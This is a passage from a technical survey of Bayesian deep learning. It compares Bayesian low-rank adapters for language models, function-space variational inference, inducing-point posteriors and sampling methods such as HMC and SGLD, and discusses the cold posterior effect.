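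The gain was smaller on less familiar questions. Wang and colleagues trained the model on OpenBookQA, another set of school science questions, and tested it on college chemistry and physics. BLoB reduced the negative log-likelihood from 1.56 to 1.38 in chemistry and from 1.66 to 1.46 in physics. Neither result is meaningfully better than assigning equal probability to every answer.

### Successors to BLoB

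Later methods reduce the number of random quantities further. ScalaBL, introduced in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025), places a diagonal matrix of eight random numbers between $B$ and $A$ and fixes everything else. It adds 912 parameters to the adapters of Qwen2.5-7B, while BLoB adds about 1.6 million. On ARC-Challenge, the calibration error was 0.050 for ScalaBL, 0.040 for BLoB and 0.101 for ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracies were within a point of each other.

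The 912 parameters are the means and variances of 456 random numbers. A full covariance over the 456 numbers, including correlations between layers, would take only 0.4 megabytes. ScalaBL still treats them as independent, so it does not use what it saves to represent a richer posterior.

ScalaBL also works on Qwen2.5-32B, where Laplace's method ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor. Ordinary fine-tuning was better calibrated at this size, and an ensemble of three adapters often gave the best results. On the smallest training set, ScalaBL's calibration error was 0.109, compared with 0.129 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.075 for BLoB.

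*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to an adapter after training. The method, TFB, searches for the largest noise level that changes performance on a reference data set by less than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance therefore sets the amount of uncertainty, and TFB does not use an ELBO.

DALorRA, the method in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), randomly switches each of an adapter's eight components on or off with learned probabilities. This resembles dropout, but the prior also covers on–off patterns, so the KL divergence is well defined. DALorRA adds 520 parameters to the adapters of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the paper's results averaged over six question sets, and over college chemistry and physics after training on OpenBookQA. C-LoRA adjusts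 the uncertainty to each input.

| Method | Accuracy, six sets | Calibration error, six sets | Accuracy, college science | Negative log-likelihood, college science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 0.121 | 44.1% | 2.08 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 85.8% | 0.102 | 47.0% | 1.45 |
| C-LoRA | 84.3% | 0.089 | 43.0% | 1.77 |
| TFB | 84.3% | 0.049 | 44.6% | 1.30 |
| BLoB | 84.5% | 0.047 | 45.4% | 1.26 |
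| DALorRA | 85.1% | 0.041 | 48.6% | 1.25 |

BLoB, TFB and DALorRA cut calibration error by more than half with little or no loss of accuracy. The differences among the three are small, and the college tests have only about 100 questions each. Averaging ten draws made DALorRA six to eight times slower than ordinary LoRA at answering questions, and BLoB about ten times slower.

*BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) uses a small additional network to set the noise level for each input. The weights have a different distribution for every input, so the method does not approximate a single weight posterior. The noise seems to help mainly as a regulariser. Average accuracy on eight common-sense benchmarks rose from 80.8 to 84.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B, and from 77.6 to 79.8 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

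### Comparison with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can improve calibration without a distribution over weights. It adjusts a trained model's confidence with a single number chosen on validation data, and is unrelated to tempering the likelihood. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found it competitive with BLoB and TFB on OpenBookQA for Qwen3 models of several sizes. They recommend it to users who mainly want a calibrated classifier. Some of them also developed ScalaBL, so they had no obvious reason to favour the simpler method.

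They also varied the size of the training set for Qwen3-8B. The Bayesian methods had better calibration and likelihood than ordinary fine-tuning with few examples, but all methods performed similarly with more data. This pattern is expected if the adapters capture real posterior uncertainty, though a regulariser could also produce it.

Another test added heavy noise to medical images. The ordinary model remained confident on the questions it answered wrongly, while BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB were much less confident. Temperature scaling again did about as well.

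Active learning gave clearer evidence that random weights help. The models started with ten labelled examples from a task of matching graphs to equations, and chose ten more in each round. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace's had better likelihoods than the methods without random weights. ScalaBL did especially well, while BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout. A method's calibration on standard question sets therefore did not predict how useful it was for choosing data.

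### Uncertainty in the fixed weights

The main objection to all these methods is that they treat most of the weights as known when the data have not determined them. With adapters, the noise can move a layer's output in at most eight directions out of 4,096. This noise represents the uncertainty about the adapter that remains after fine-tuning, but not any uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining.

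Sharma and colleagues reply that users need a good predictive distribution, and that fixing weights does no harm if the predictions are good. They also dispute that putting distributions on all the weights is more principled in practice, because modellers usually choose weight priors for convenience and nobody can compute the resulting posterior accurately for a large network. As evidence, they examined three HMC chains, produced using 512 specialised processors, for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. All three chains predicted the same class for 90 per cent of the ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60 per cent of images with some kinds of corruption. Resampling a single chain gave over 94 per cent agreement on ordinary and corrupted images alike, so the disagreement cannot be explained by too few samples per chain.

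They then compared partly and fully random networks on test data. The table gives their variational results for a large image classifier, the Wide ResNet-28-10, with independent Gaussians on the random weights.

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
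| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.6% | 0.189 | 78.9% | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

Every partly random network did better than the fully random one, but only the network with a random last block clearly did better than the network with no random weights. Much of the advantage over the fully random network therefore comes from avoiding the damage that mean-field training does when it is applied to the whole network. These figures don't measure how much useful uncertainty a fully random network would have under accurate inference.

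Small networks allow a fairer test, because HMC can sample all their weights. On about 50 one-dimensional observations, sampling only the first hidden layer gave as much in-between uncertainty as sampling every weight and was about seven times faster. On standard regression data sets, Sharma and colleagues sampled the weights with the largest trained values and gradually increased their number. Performance on ordinary test examples improved and then levelled off. When the test examples came from a gap in the middle of one feature's range, performance improved and then got worse as more weights became random. This supports their claim that fixing some weights need not harm predictions, even on unfamiliar inputs. However, it does not show that a partly random network reproduces the full posterior's predictions, because its predictions in the gaps were different and better.

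## Approximating the distribution over functions instead of weights

The ordinary ELBO compares distributions over weights, so it penalises differences that don't affect predictions. Function-space variational inference compares distributions over functions instead. This changes the training objective, but the approximation usually still treats the weights as independent Gaussians.

### The function-space ELBO

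Write $q(f)$ and $p(f)$ for the distributions over functions that the approximation $q(w)$ and the prior $p(w)$ define. The function-space ELBO is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid f)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(f) \,\|\, p(f)].$$

The first term is the same as in the ordinary ELBO. The second can only be smaller, because the weights determine the function and the weight-space divergence therefore splits into two parts:

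$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)] = \mathrm{KL}[q(f) \,\|\, p(f)] + \mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\big[\mathrm{KL}[q(w \mid f) \,\|\, p(w \mid f)]\big].$$

The last part compares how the two distributions divide probability among weight settings that compute the same function. It is never negative, so the function-space divergence is at most the weight-space one. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that transforming two random quantities in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the function-space ELBO is at least as close to $\log p(D)$ as the ordinary one. The two ELBOs are equal if every weight setting computes a different function.

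In the averaging model with 1,000 weights and ten observations, the mean-field distribution with exact predictions has a KL term of 744 nats in weight space and 0.74 nats in function space, leaving out the contribution of the means. The difference is exactly the invariance gap, so the function-space ELBO is highest when the predictions are exact.

The wide linear network that reverted to the prior also benefits. Suppose one of its $M$ hidden units has an incoming weight fixed at $\sqrt{M}$ and an outgoing weight with mean 0.91 and standard deviation 0.30, and all other weights are practically zero. The slope then has the same distribution as under the exact posterior at infinite width. With 10,000 units, moving that incoming weight to 100 adds 5,000 nats to the weight-space KL term, but the function-space objective depends only on the distribution of the slope.

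The gain comes entirely from redundancy in the weights, where different weight vectors give the same function. In linear regression with inputs that can vary in every direction, each weight vector gives a different function. Odgers and colleagues point out that the two objectives therefore coincide, so the errors of the mean-field fit remain.

### Training a functional variational network

In *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training method. They also replaced the prior over weights with a Gaussian process, so that users can directly specify a preference for smooth or periodic functions. To make the KL term computable, they proved that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum, over all finite sets of inputs (called measurement sets), of the KL divergence between their output distributions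 at those inputs.

  1. Fit the Gaussian process's settings to the training data, then fix it as the prior.
  2. Take a batch of training inputs and add random inputs from the region where predictions will be needed. Together these form the measurement set.
  3. Draw several sets of weights from the mean-field distribution and compute the outputs $f$ of each network on the measurement set.
  4. Estimate the gradient of the KL term with respect to the variational parameters $\theta$, which is the average of $(\partial f/\partial\theta)^\top\big(\nabla_f \log q(f) - \nabla_f \log p(f)\big)$. The Gaussian process supplies the second gradient exactly. There is no formula for $q(f)$, so a method called the spectral Stein gradient estimator approximates the first from the sampled outputs.
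  5. Combine this with the gradient of the log-likelihood and update the means and variances.

Sun and colleagues first searched for the measurement set with the largest divergence, as their theorem suggests, but the resulting networks generalised poorly, and they got better results with random points. They explain that the set with the largest divergence probably lies close to the training data, where the network has learned most, so nothing makes the network follow the prior elsewhere.

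A finite set still underestimates the divergence. Sun and colleagues compensated by weighting the KL term as if each batch were the whole data set. On protein data with about 36,600 training examples and 500 in each batch, this weighting multiplies the KL term by about 73, which is the opposite of likelihood tempering.

Burt and colleagues tested these approximations in linear regression, where the exact posterior is available. Every version with a finite measurement set overfitted to some extent. If the set never changes, the prior constrains the function only at those points, and the fitted mean behaves like maximum likelihood in all other directions. Drawing a new set at each step worked best. Adding the Stein estimator moved the fit much further from the posterior on the Boston housing and concrete data.

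The method performed about as well when networks grew. Sun and colleagues tested it on tasks in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and learns from the reward, and they scored the reward lost on a scale where choosing at random gives 100. Widening a network with one hidden layer from 50 to 500 units raised Bayes by Backprop's score from 52.7 to 66.2, while the functional network's score stayed at about 41. However, the Gaussian process used as its prior scored 41.7 on its own, as did Monte Carlo dropout.

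The functional networks had a better test likelihood than Bayes by Backprop on four of five small regression data sets. Of five larger ones, they did better on two, worse on two and equally well on one.

### When the divergence is infinite

Burt and colleagues proved that with a Gaussian process prior, the divergence these steps approximate is normally infinite. A simple example is a linear function with one weight, $f(x) = wx$. Its values at the inputs 1 and 2 are $w$ and $2w$, so the pair lies on a line in the plane whatever the distribution of $w$. A Gaussian process that allows the two values to vary separately spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives the line probability zero. The KL divergence is infinite whenever $q$ gives probability one to a set that $p$ gives probability zero.

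A network with $k$ weights has the same problem at $k+1$ inputs, because its possible outputs lie on a surface of at most $k$ dimensions. The function-space ELBO is then minus infinity for every choice of means and variances, so maximising it cannot distinguish between them. This result applies to nearly all networks in use and to any Gaussian process that doesn't reduce to a finite number of random coefficients.

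Priors other than Gaussian processes can also make the divergence infinite. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 50 units and a single input almost always has 50 kinks, and one with 51 units has 51. The divergence between their distributions over functions is therefore infinite, provided their weight distributions have densities. The data-processing inequality does not help in either case because, as Zhang and Randrianarisoa note, it gives no bound when the prior is set directly on functions.

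A network may still approximate a Gaussian process well. The KL divergence reflects the mismatch in dimension no matter how close the predictions are.

Sun and colleagues had anticipated that the divergence could be infinite, and relied on finite measurement sets and a little noise on the outputs. Suppose $w$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the prior gives the values at 1 and 2 a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.5. The divergence is 2.4 nats when noise of variance 0.01 is added to both values, and 11.6 nats when the noise variance is $10^{-10}$. Each further tenfold reduction in the noise variance adds 1.15 nats. This increase is almost the same for any variance of $w$, so the objective can still be used to rank approximations in this example. That may be why training worked despite the infinite limit, but the ELBO's usual guarantee does not cover this objective.

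### Linearised networks

Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid the infinite divergence by keeping a prior over the weights of the same network. The data-processing inequality then keeps the function-space divergence below the finite weight-space one. To compute it without the Stein estimator, they replace the network in the KL term with a linear approximation around the mean weights $m$:

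$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; m) + J(x)(w - m),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance $S$, the outputs at any set of inputs are Gaussian with covariance $J S J^\top$, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians has a formula.

Rudner and colleagues make three further approximations to keep the computation tractable in large networks. They compute the last layer's contribution to the covariance exactly and estimate the other layers' contributions from a single random draw. They replace the supremum with the largest divergence among a few randomly drawn measurement sets. They also linearise the approximation and the prior around different means, so the bound on the original divergence may not hold for the one they compute.

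Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, restore the Gaussian process prior and change the divergence. They use the same linearisation, draw $M$ random measurement points and compute the divergence between

$$\mathcal{N}(m_q,\, J S J^\top + \gamma M I) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{N}(m_p,\, K + \gamma M I),$$

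where $m_q$ and $m_p$ are the mean outputs and $K$ is the Gaussian process's covariance at those points. For any positive $\gamma$, this estimate approaches a finite limit as $M$ grows, the regularised KL divergence. The limit equals the ordinary divergence as $\gamma$ goes to zero, if that is finite.

The objective is well defined, but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, and a larger $\gamma$ weakens the prior. Cinquin and Bamler mostly set $\gamma$ to $10^{-10}$. The proven upper bound on the estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$ but grows roughly as $1/\gamma^3$, so it is too large to be useful at that setting. In their tests, the estimate settled quickly for smooth priors and slowly for rough ones.

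The extra computation grows with $M^3$ and hardly depends on the size of the network. With 100 measurement points on the Boston housing data, training took 44 seconds, compared with 36 for Rudner and colleagues' method and 38 for ordinary mean-field inference.

Cinquin and Bamler compared methods on 11 regression data sets, using independent Gaussian weights throughout. Their method had a better test likelihood than ordinary mean-field inference on nine data sets, and a better one than Rudner and colleagues' method on ten. They also measured Wasserstein distance from the exact Gaussian process posterior on data sets small enough to compute it. On the concrete data, the distance was 0.050 for their method, 0.065 for that of Sun and colleagues, and 0.013 for a standard sparse approximation to the Gaussian process, which uses no neural network.

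The networks also did worse than the exact Gaussian process in a test on ocean currents, which used 20 velocity measurements and a prior that encoded the physics of fluids. The log-likelihood was −0.5 for the exact process, −6.6 for Cinquin and Bamler's network and −22.7 for Rudner and colleagues'. The case for a network is stronger on large data sets, where the exact process takes too much computation, and on inputs such as images.

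### Measurement points for images

With one or two input features, a few hundred random points cover the region of interest. A small greyscale image has 784 pixels, so no feasible number of points covers the space of images, and the user has to decide where the prior should apply. Rudner and colleagues compared two choices, random single-colour images and images from a related data set. The related images were Japanese characters from KMNIST for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, and images from CIFAR-100 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detection scores run from 0.5, which is chance, to 1. NotMNIST is a set of letters in various typefaces.

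| Method | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Detecting NotMNIST | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Detecting SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable weights | 91.7% | 0.75 | 93.2% | 0.95 |
| Mean-field, ordinary ELBO | 91.0% | 0.89 | 90.0% | 0.92 |
| Function space, single-colour images | 93.1% | 0.95 | 93.4% | 0.95 |
| Function space, related images | 93.5% | 0.97 | 93.6% | 0.98 |
| Ensemble | 92.5% | 0.83 | 95.1% | 0.98 |

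On CIFAR-10, the function-space objective recovered the accuracy that ordinary mean-field training lost. It also had an advantage in detecting unfamiliar images when the measurement points were related images, which gave the network unlabelled examples of what it should be uncertain about. The competing methods did not have these examples. With single-colour images as measurement points, the function-space method did no better than a network using the most probable weights. In diagnosing eye disease from retinal photographs, Monte Carlo dropout did better than the function-space method.

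Cinquin and Bamler found the same dependence with only 20 to 25 measurement points per step. Their Fashion-MNIST network distinguished clothing from handwritten digits with 85 per cent accuracy when half the points were random noise and half were training images. Accuracy rose to 99.7 per cent when the points were KMNIST characters, which resemble the digits far more than the clothing. Using KMNIST characters also raised the calibration error on ordinary test images from 0.020 to 0.042.

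### Expressiveness limits under a function-space objective

A function-space objective can help select a better distribution from the variational family, but it cannot add distributions to that family. The bound on in-between uncertainty in shallow mean-field networks therefore still applies. Sun and colleagues report a likely example from fitting networks to 20 points from a cubic curve. They describe a network with one hidden layer of 100 units as "not expressive enough to generate diverse predictions", while their larger networks gave consistent predictions.

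Linearising does not remove the bound either. With independent weights, the variance of a linearised network is $\sum_i s_i J_i(x)^2$, where $s_i$ is the variance of weight $i$. Suppose the network has one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, and two clusters lie on opposite sides of zero. At a point between the clusters and closer to zero than both, the variance is again at most the sum of the variances at the clusters. This is because any hidden unit active at that point is also active at one of the clusters, where its incoming and outgoing weights each contribute at least as much variance.

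Two hidden layers allow a closer approximation than one. Cinquin and Bamler's tanh networks with two layers of 30 units came close to the exact Gaussian process posterior on data with a gap in the middle. But small ReLU networks underfitted when the prior was smooth and lost their uncertainty when it was rough.

### Posteriors built from inducing points

Ober and Aitchison (2020), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*, enlarge the variational family instead. They keep the ordinary weight-space ELBO, which is finite, but define the distribution over weights by the outputs each layer should produce for a small set of artificial inputs, called inducing points. Once the earlier layers of a regression network are fixed, the best distribution for the last layer is the exact posterior of a linear regression on the features those layers produce. The paper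 extends this idea to every layer.

  1. Learn a set of inducing inputs and, for each layer, a set of target outputs $V$ with a precision matrix $\Lambda$.
  2. At the first layer, carry out a Bayesian linear regression from the inducing inputs to that layer's targets. If $\Phi$ contains the inputs to the layer and $P$ is the prior precision of the weights entering a unit, those weights have covariance $\Sigma = (P + \Phi^\top \Lambda \Phi)^{-1}$ and mean $\Sigma \Phi^\top \Lambda v$, where $v$ is the unit's column of $V$.
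  3. Draw the layer's weights from this distribution and pass both the inducing points and the real data through the layer.
  4. Repeat at the next layer, using the transformed inducing points as its inputs.
  5. Add up $\log q - \log p$ over the layers to estimate the KL term.

Each layer's distribution therefore depends on the weights already drawn for the layers below, and the joint distribution over all layers is not Gaussian. In the network with a single hidden unit, $f(x) = v\max(0, ux)$, the data fixed the slope $uv$ at about 1. Suppose $v$ has a standard Gaussian prior and there is one inducing point at $x = 1$, with a target of 1 and a precision of 100. The regression then gives $v$ a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10 if the draw of $u$ is 1, and a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.025 if it is 4. The slope has a standard deviation of about 0.1 in both cases,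 so the approximation follows the curved ridge, which an independent Gaussian could only partly cover.

Ober and Aitchison trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units on two separated clusters of data. Of the variational methods they tried, this one came closest to HMC, with good uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. An approximation with independent weights gave unreasonable error bars there, as did a version with separate inducing points for each layer, which makes the layers independent.

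They also trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without tempering or data augmentation. The ELBO is in nats per training image, and the times are for one pass through MNIST.

| Approximation | Accuracy | Test log-likelihood | ELBO | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weights | 80.3% | −0.58 | −1.06 | 19 |
| Inducing points, independent layers | 79.0% | −0.62 | −0.84 | 33 |
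| Independent weights, inducing points in last layer | 83.3% | −0.49 | −0.91 | 25 |
| Inducing points shared by all layers | 86.7% | −0.40 | −0.68 | 65 |

All four rows use the same prior, so their ELBOs are comparable. Over 50,000 images, sharing inducing points across the layers brings the approximation about 19,000 nats closer to the posterior than using independent weights does. The approximation in the second row is closer to the posterior than the one in the third but predicts worse, which suggests that dependence between layers matters more for predictions than some of the dependence within them.

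Computation limits this method more than memory does. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, 500 inducing points need 500,000 targets and at most 250,000 precision entries, while the mean-field family needs 2 million numbers. But each step inverts a square matrix with one row for each input to a unit. In a convolutional layer, the number of inputs is the number of channels times the size of the filter. Going from the 32 channels of Ober and Aitchison's network to the 512 of ResNet-18's last layers makes the inversion take about 4,000 times as much computation.

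They could not scale the full method to ResNet-18, so they used inducing points only in its last layer. With data augmentation and the KL term reduced to a twentieth, this reached 92.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.5 per cent for independent weights in every layer.

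## Sampling, ensembles and Laplace's method compared with variational inference

Ober and Aitchison evaluated their inducing points against HMC, a sampling method. Sampling methods do not use a variational family. They produce a list of weight settings, each a complete network, and average the networks' predictions. The list can reflect any correlation between weights without storing it explicitly, and can include settings from several modes.

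Storing 1,000 samples of a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights takes 4 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the layer's full covariance matrix. If a prediction is roughly Gaussian, 1,000 independent samples give its standard deviation to within about 2 per cent, however many weights the network has. However, independent samples from the posterior are difficult to obtain.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

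HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape of height $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$. Including the unknown $p(D)$ would only shift the height by a constant, so HMC can run without it. One iteration runs as follows.

  1. Give every weight a random Gaussian velocity.
  2. Compute the gradient of $U$ on the full training set, adjust the velocities and move the weights a short distance. Repeat this many times.
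  3. Add up the energy, which is $U$ plus half the sum of the squared velocities, at the start and at the end. If it has risen by $\Delta$, accept the new weights with probability $e^{-\Delta}$ and otherwise keep the old ones. If it has not risen, accept them.
  4. Record the weights as a sample and return to the first step.

If the simulation were perfect, it would conserve energy and HMC would accept every move. Simulating in finite time steps causes errors, and the third stage of HMC, which accepts or rejects each move, corrects the resulting bias. For example, a move that raises the energy by 0.5 has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance. In the long run, the chain visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability.

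The computation is heavy because the steps must be small enough for the narrowest direction of the posterior, while the trajectory must be long enough to cross the widest. Each step also needs a pass through all the training data.

### Sampling from small batches

Stochastic-gradient sampling replaces the full gradient with an estimate $\hat g$ from a small batch and leaves out the accept-or-reject step. The simplest version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats the update

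$$w \leftarrow w - \varepsilon\, \hat g + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\; \xi ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this is ordinary SGD.

Both shortcuts introduce bias. In the averaging model with one weight and ten observations, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.30. If the observations have variance 1 around their mean and each update uses one of them at random, SGLD gives a standard deviation of 0.38 at a step size of 0.01 and 0.31 at 0.001. The smaller step nearly removes the error but makes the chain move ten times more slowly.

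*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) used a version with momentum and varied the step size in cycles. Each cycle begins with large steps to move quickly and ends with tiny ones to reduce the error. The method keeps one sample at the end of each cycle. In the paper's image experiment, 1,500 passes through the data (epochs) gave 27 samples.

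### Ensembles, Laplace's method and SWAG

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained in the ordinary way from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg find that methods that reach several modes of the posterior, as ensembles do, consistently give the best uncertainty estimates. Each member is a single point in weight space, so an ensemble leaves out the spread of the posterior around each mode.

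The averaging model with ten weights shows the effect of leaving this out. If the members start at draws from the prior and train without weight decay, training changes only the average of each member's weights. All members therefore end with the same average but keep the initial random differences between their weights. The ensemble gives the output a variance of 0, when the exact value is 0.09, but gives the difference between two weights the correct variance of 20. The mean-field fit overestimates the variance of the output, at 0.50, and underestimates the variance of the difference, at 10.

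Laplace's method approximates the posterior with the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\hat w, H^{-1})$, where $\hat w$ is one trained network's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ at $\hat w$. The approximation is exact in a linear model. In a network, it captures correlations near one mode, but the curvature there may poorly reflect the posterior's shape further away. This is why the method did much worse than variational fits in Barber and Bishop's two-parameter example.

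The matrix $H$ also has as many entries as a full covariance, so practitioners usually keep only its diagonal, its last-layer block, or a compact factored form for each layer. In a linear model, the diagonal version equals the best mean-field fit, so it has the same errors.

SWAG, which Wesley Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, records the weights at intervals as SGD continues after training and fits a Gaussian to them. The Gaussian has a variance for each weight and typically uses about 20 stored deviations from the mean to represent correlations. The spread of the recorded weights depends on the training settings as well as on the posterior. In the single-weight example, the weight's standard deviation under SGD without added noise is 0.22 at a step size of 0.01 and 0.07 at 0.001. MultiSWAG repeats the procedure for each member of an ensemble, so it represents several modes with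 some spread around each.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, compared HMC with most of these methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table uses their settings for HMC, SGLD and the ensemble, and their number of mean-field draws. One ordinary training run in the table is 200 epochs.

| Method | What it captures | Training | Numbers stored per weight | Passes per prediction |
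|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Correlations and any modes it reaches | 300,000 runs | 720 | 720 |
| SGLD, one chain | The same, with some bias | 50 runs | 900 | 900 |
| Deep ensemble | Several modes, no spread around them | 50 runs | 50 | 50 |
| SWAG, rank 20 | One mode, some correlations | 1 run and extra epochs | 22 | One per draw |
| Laplace, last layer | One mode, last-layer correlations | 1 run and a pass through the data | 1, plus the last-layer covariance | 1 |
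| Mean-field | One mode, no correlations | 1 run and variational training | 2 | 50 |

An ensemble's storage can rule it out on small devices, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) points out.

### Full HMC on a modern image classifier

Izmailov and colleagues wanted the best reference they could get, however much computation it took. They used a ResNet-20 but replaced its batch normalisation, because batch normalisation makes the prediction for one training image depend on the others in its batch. They trained on 40,960 images without data augmentation, the random flips and crops that image classifiers usually rely on.

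Each HMC sample took 70,248 steps. Larger steps would have reduced the computation, but in a short test, steps ten times as large lowered the average acceptance probability from 72 to 22 per cent. Three chains ran on 512 specialised processors. The first 50 samples of each chain were discarded and the next 240 kept. The total computation exceeded 60 million epochs.

The next table compares predictions on the ordinary test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Agreement is the share of images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is the average amount of probability that must be moved between classes to turn one prediction into the other. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

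| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling, momentum and cycles | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
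| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |

Mean-field inference was the furthest from HMC of the methods that average over several networks. Ensembles, which many researchers regard as a non-Bayesian alternative, were closer. If 0.074 is the smallest distance we can expect, given how much the HMC chains differ from each other, mean-field inference closed about half of the gap between one ordinary network and HMC. The ensemble closed two thirds, and the best stochastic-gradient sampler more than three quarters. These figures are for one mean-field fit. The comparison did not include the ensembles of mean-field fits that later did well in the NeurIPS competition.

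On the corrupted images, HMC had the lowest accuracy, slightly below that of one ordinary network. This is probably because the exact posterior stays as wide as the prior in directions that the training images leave undetermined, and noise in an image can make the prediction depend on those directions. In the averaging model, the difference between two weights is such a direction. Ordinary training with weight decay sets this difference to zero, which is overconfident but makes predictions less erratic. Consistent with this explanation, Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling the posterior made HMC considerably more robust to noise.

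HMC was somewhat better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images. It scored 0.88 at detecting house numbers, and the ensemble scored 0.85 (chance is 0.5). Their scores were almost equal for photographs from CIFAR-100.

### Whether the chains had converged

No test can prove that a chain has explored the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used a standard diagnostic, $\hat R$, which compares the variance of the pooled samples from all chains with the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means each chain covers the same range as all of them together. On CIFAR-10, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities. On IMDB, a set of film reviews they classified with a recurrent network, it was below 1.1 for 98 per cent.

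$\hat R$ was very large for some weights, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. This matters less for predictions, since weights in different regions may represent similar functions. $\hat R$ also cannot detect a region that none of the three chains found.

Sharma and colleagues later found that the CIFAR-10 chains often disagreed on corrupted images, which is a stronger reason for doubt. HMC is therefore a good but imperfect reference on ordinary test images and a much weaker one on corrupted images. Its poor accuracy on corrupted images could partly reflect incomplete sampling, although the stochastic-gradient samplers that matched HMC most closely on those images were also less accurate than plain SGLD.

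### The cold posterior effect

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel and colleagues questioned whether the exact posterior was worth approximating. They applied stochastic-gradient sampling to a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network on IMDB, varying the temperature $T$ of the whole posterior. At $T = 1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of one ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 greatly improved both accuracy and likelihood, and the averaged predictions were still better than the single network's at 0.0001. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They called this the cold posterior effect.

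To test whether the sampler caused the effect, they generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, for which $T = 1$ must be best on average. Both HMC and their sampler performed best at $T = 1$, and their predictions agreed closely. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect on real data. However, the small networks had only ten units per layer, so this agreement does not guarantee accurate sampling of a ResNet-20. In mean-field networks, the approximation can also make cooling useful because it overestimates the predictive variance on familiar inputs, as Odgers and colleagues showed for linear models.

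Data augmentation is the best-supported explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. When Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. If the network trains on many altered copies of each image but the likelihood counts each image only once, the posterior may be too wide. For example, if the copies of an image carried as much information as five separate images, setting $T = 0.2$ would give them the right weight. Wenzel and colleagues had removed both augmentation and batch normalisation and still saw an effect, but they called that experiment slightly inconclusive.

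Augmentation cannot explain the IMDB result, because that experiment did not use it. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC and found that $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood on IMDB. But they used a prior variance of 1/40, while Wenzel and colleagues used 1, so the difference could come from either the prior or the sampler.

Wenzel and colleagues also found direct evidence against their prior. A ResNet-20 with weights drawn from that prior typically assigned most training images to the same few classes. Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect on CIFAR-10, and larger networks needed lower temperatures.

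Another explanation is that the makers of a data set may have kept only images with clear labels, in which case the labels contain less noise than the usual likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this selection can explain only part of the effect.

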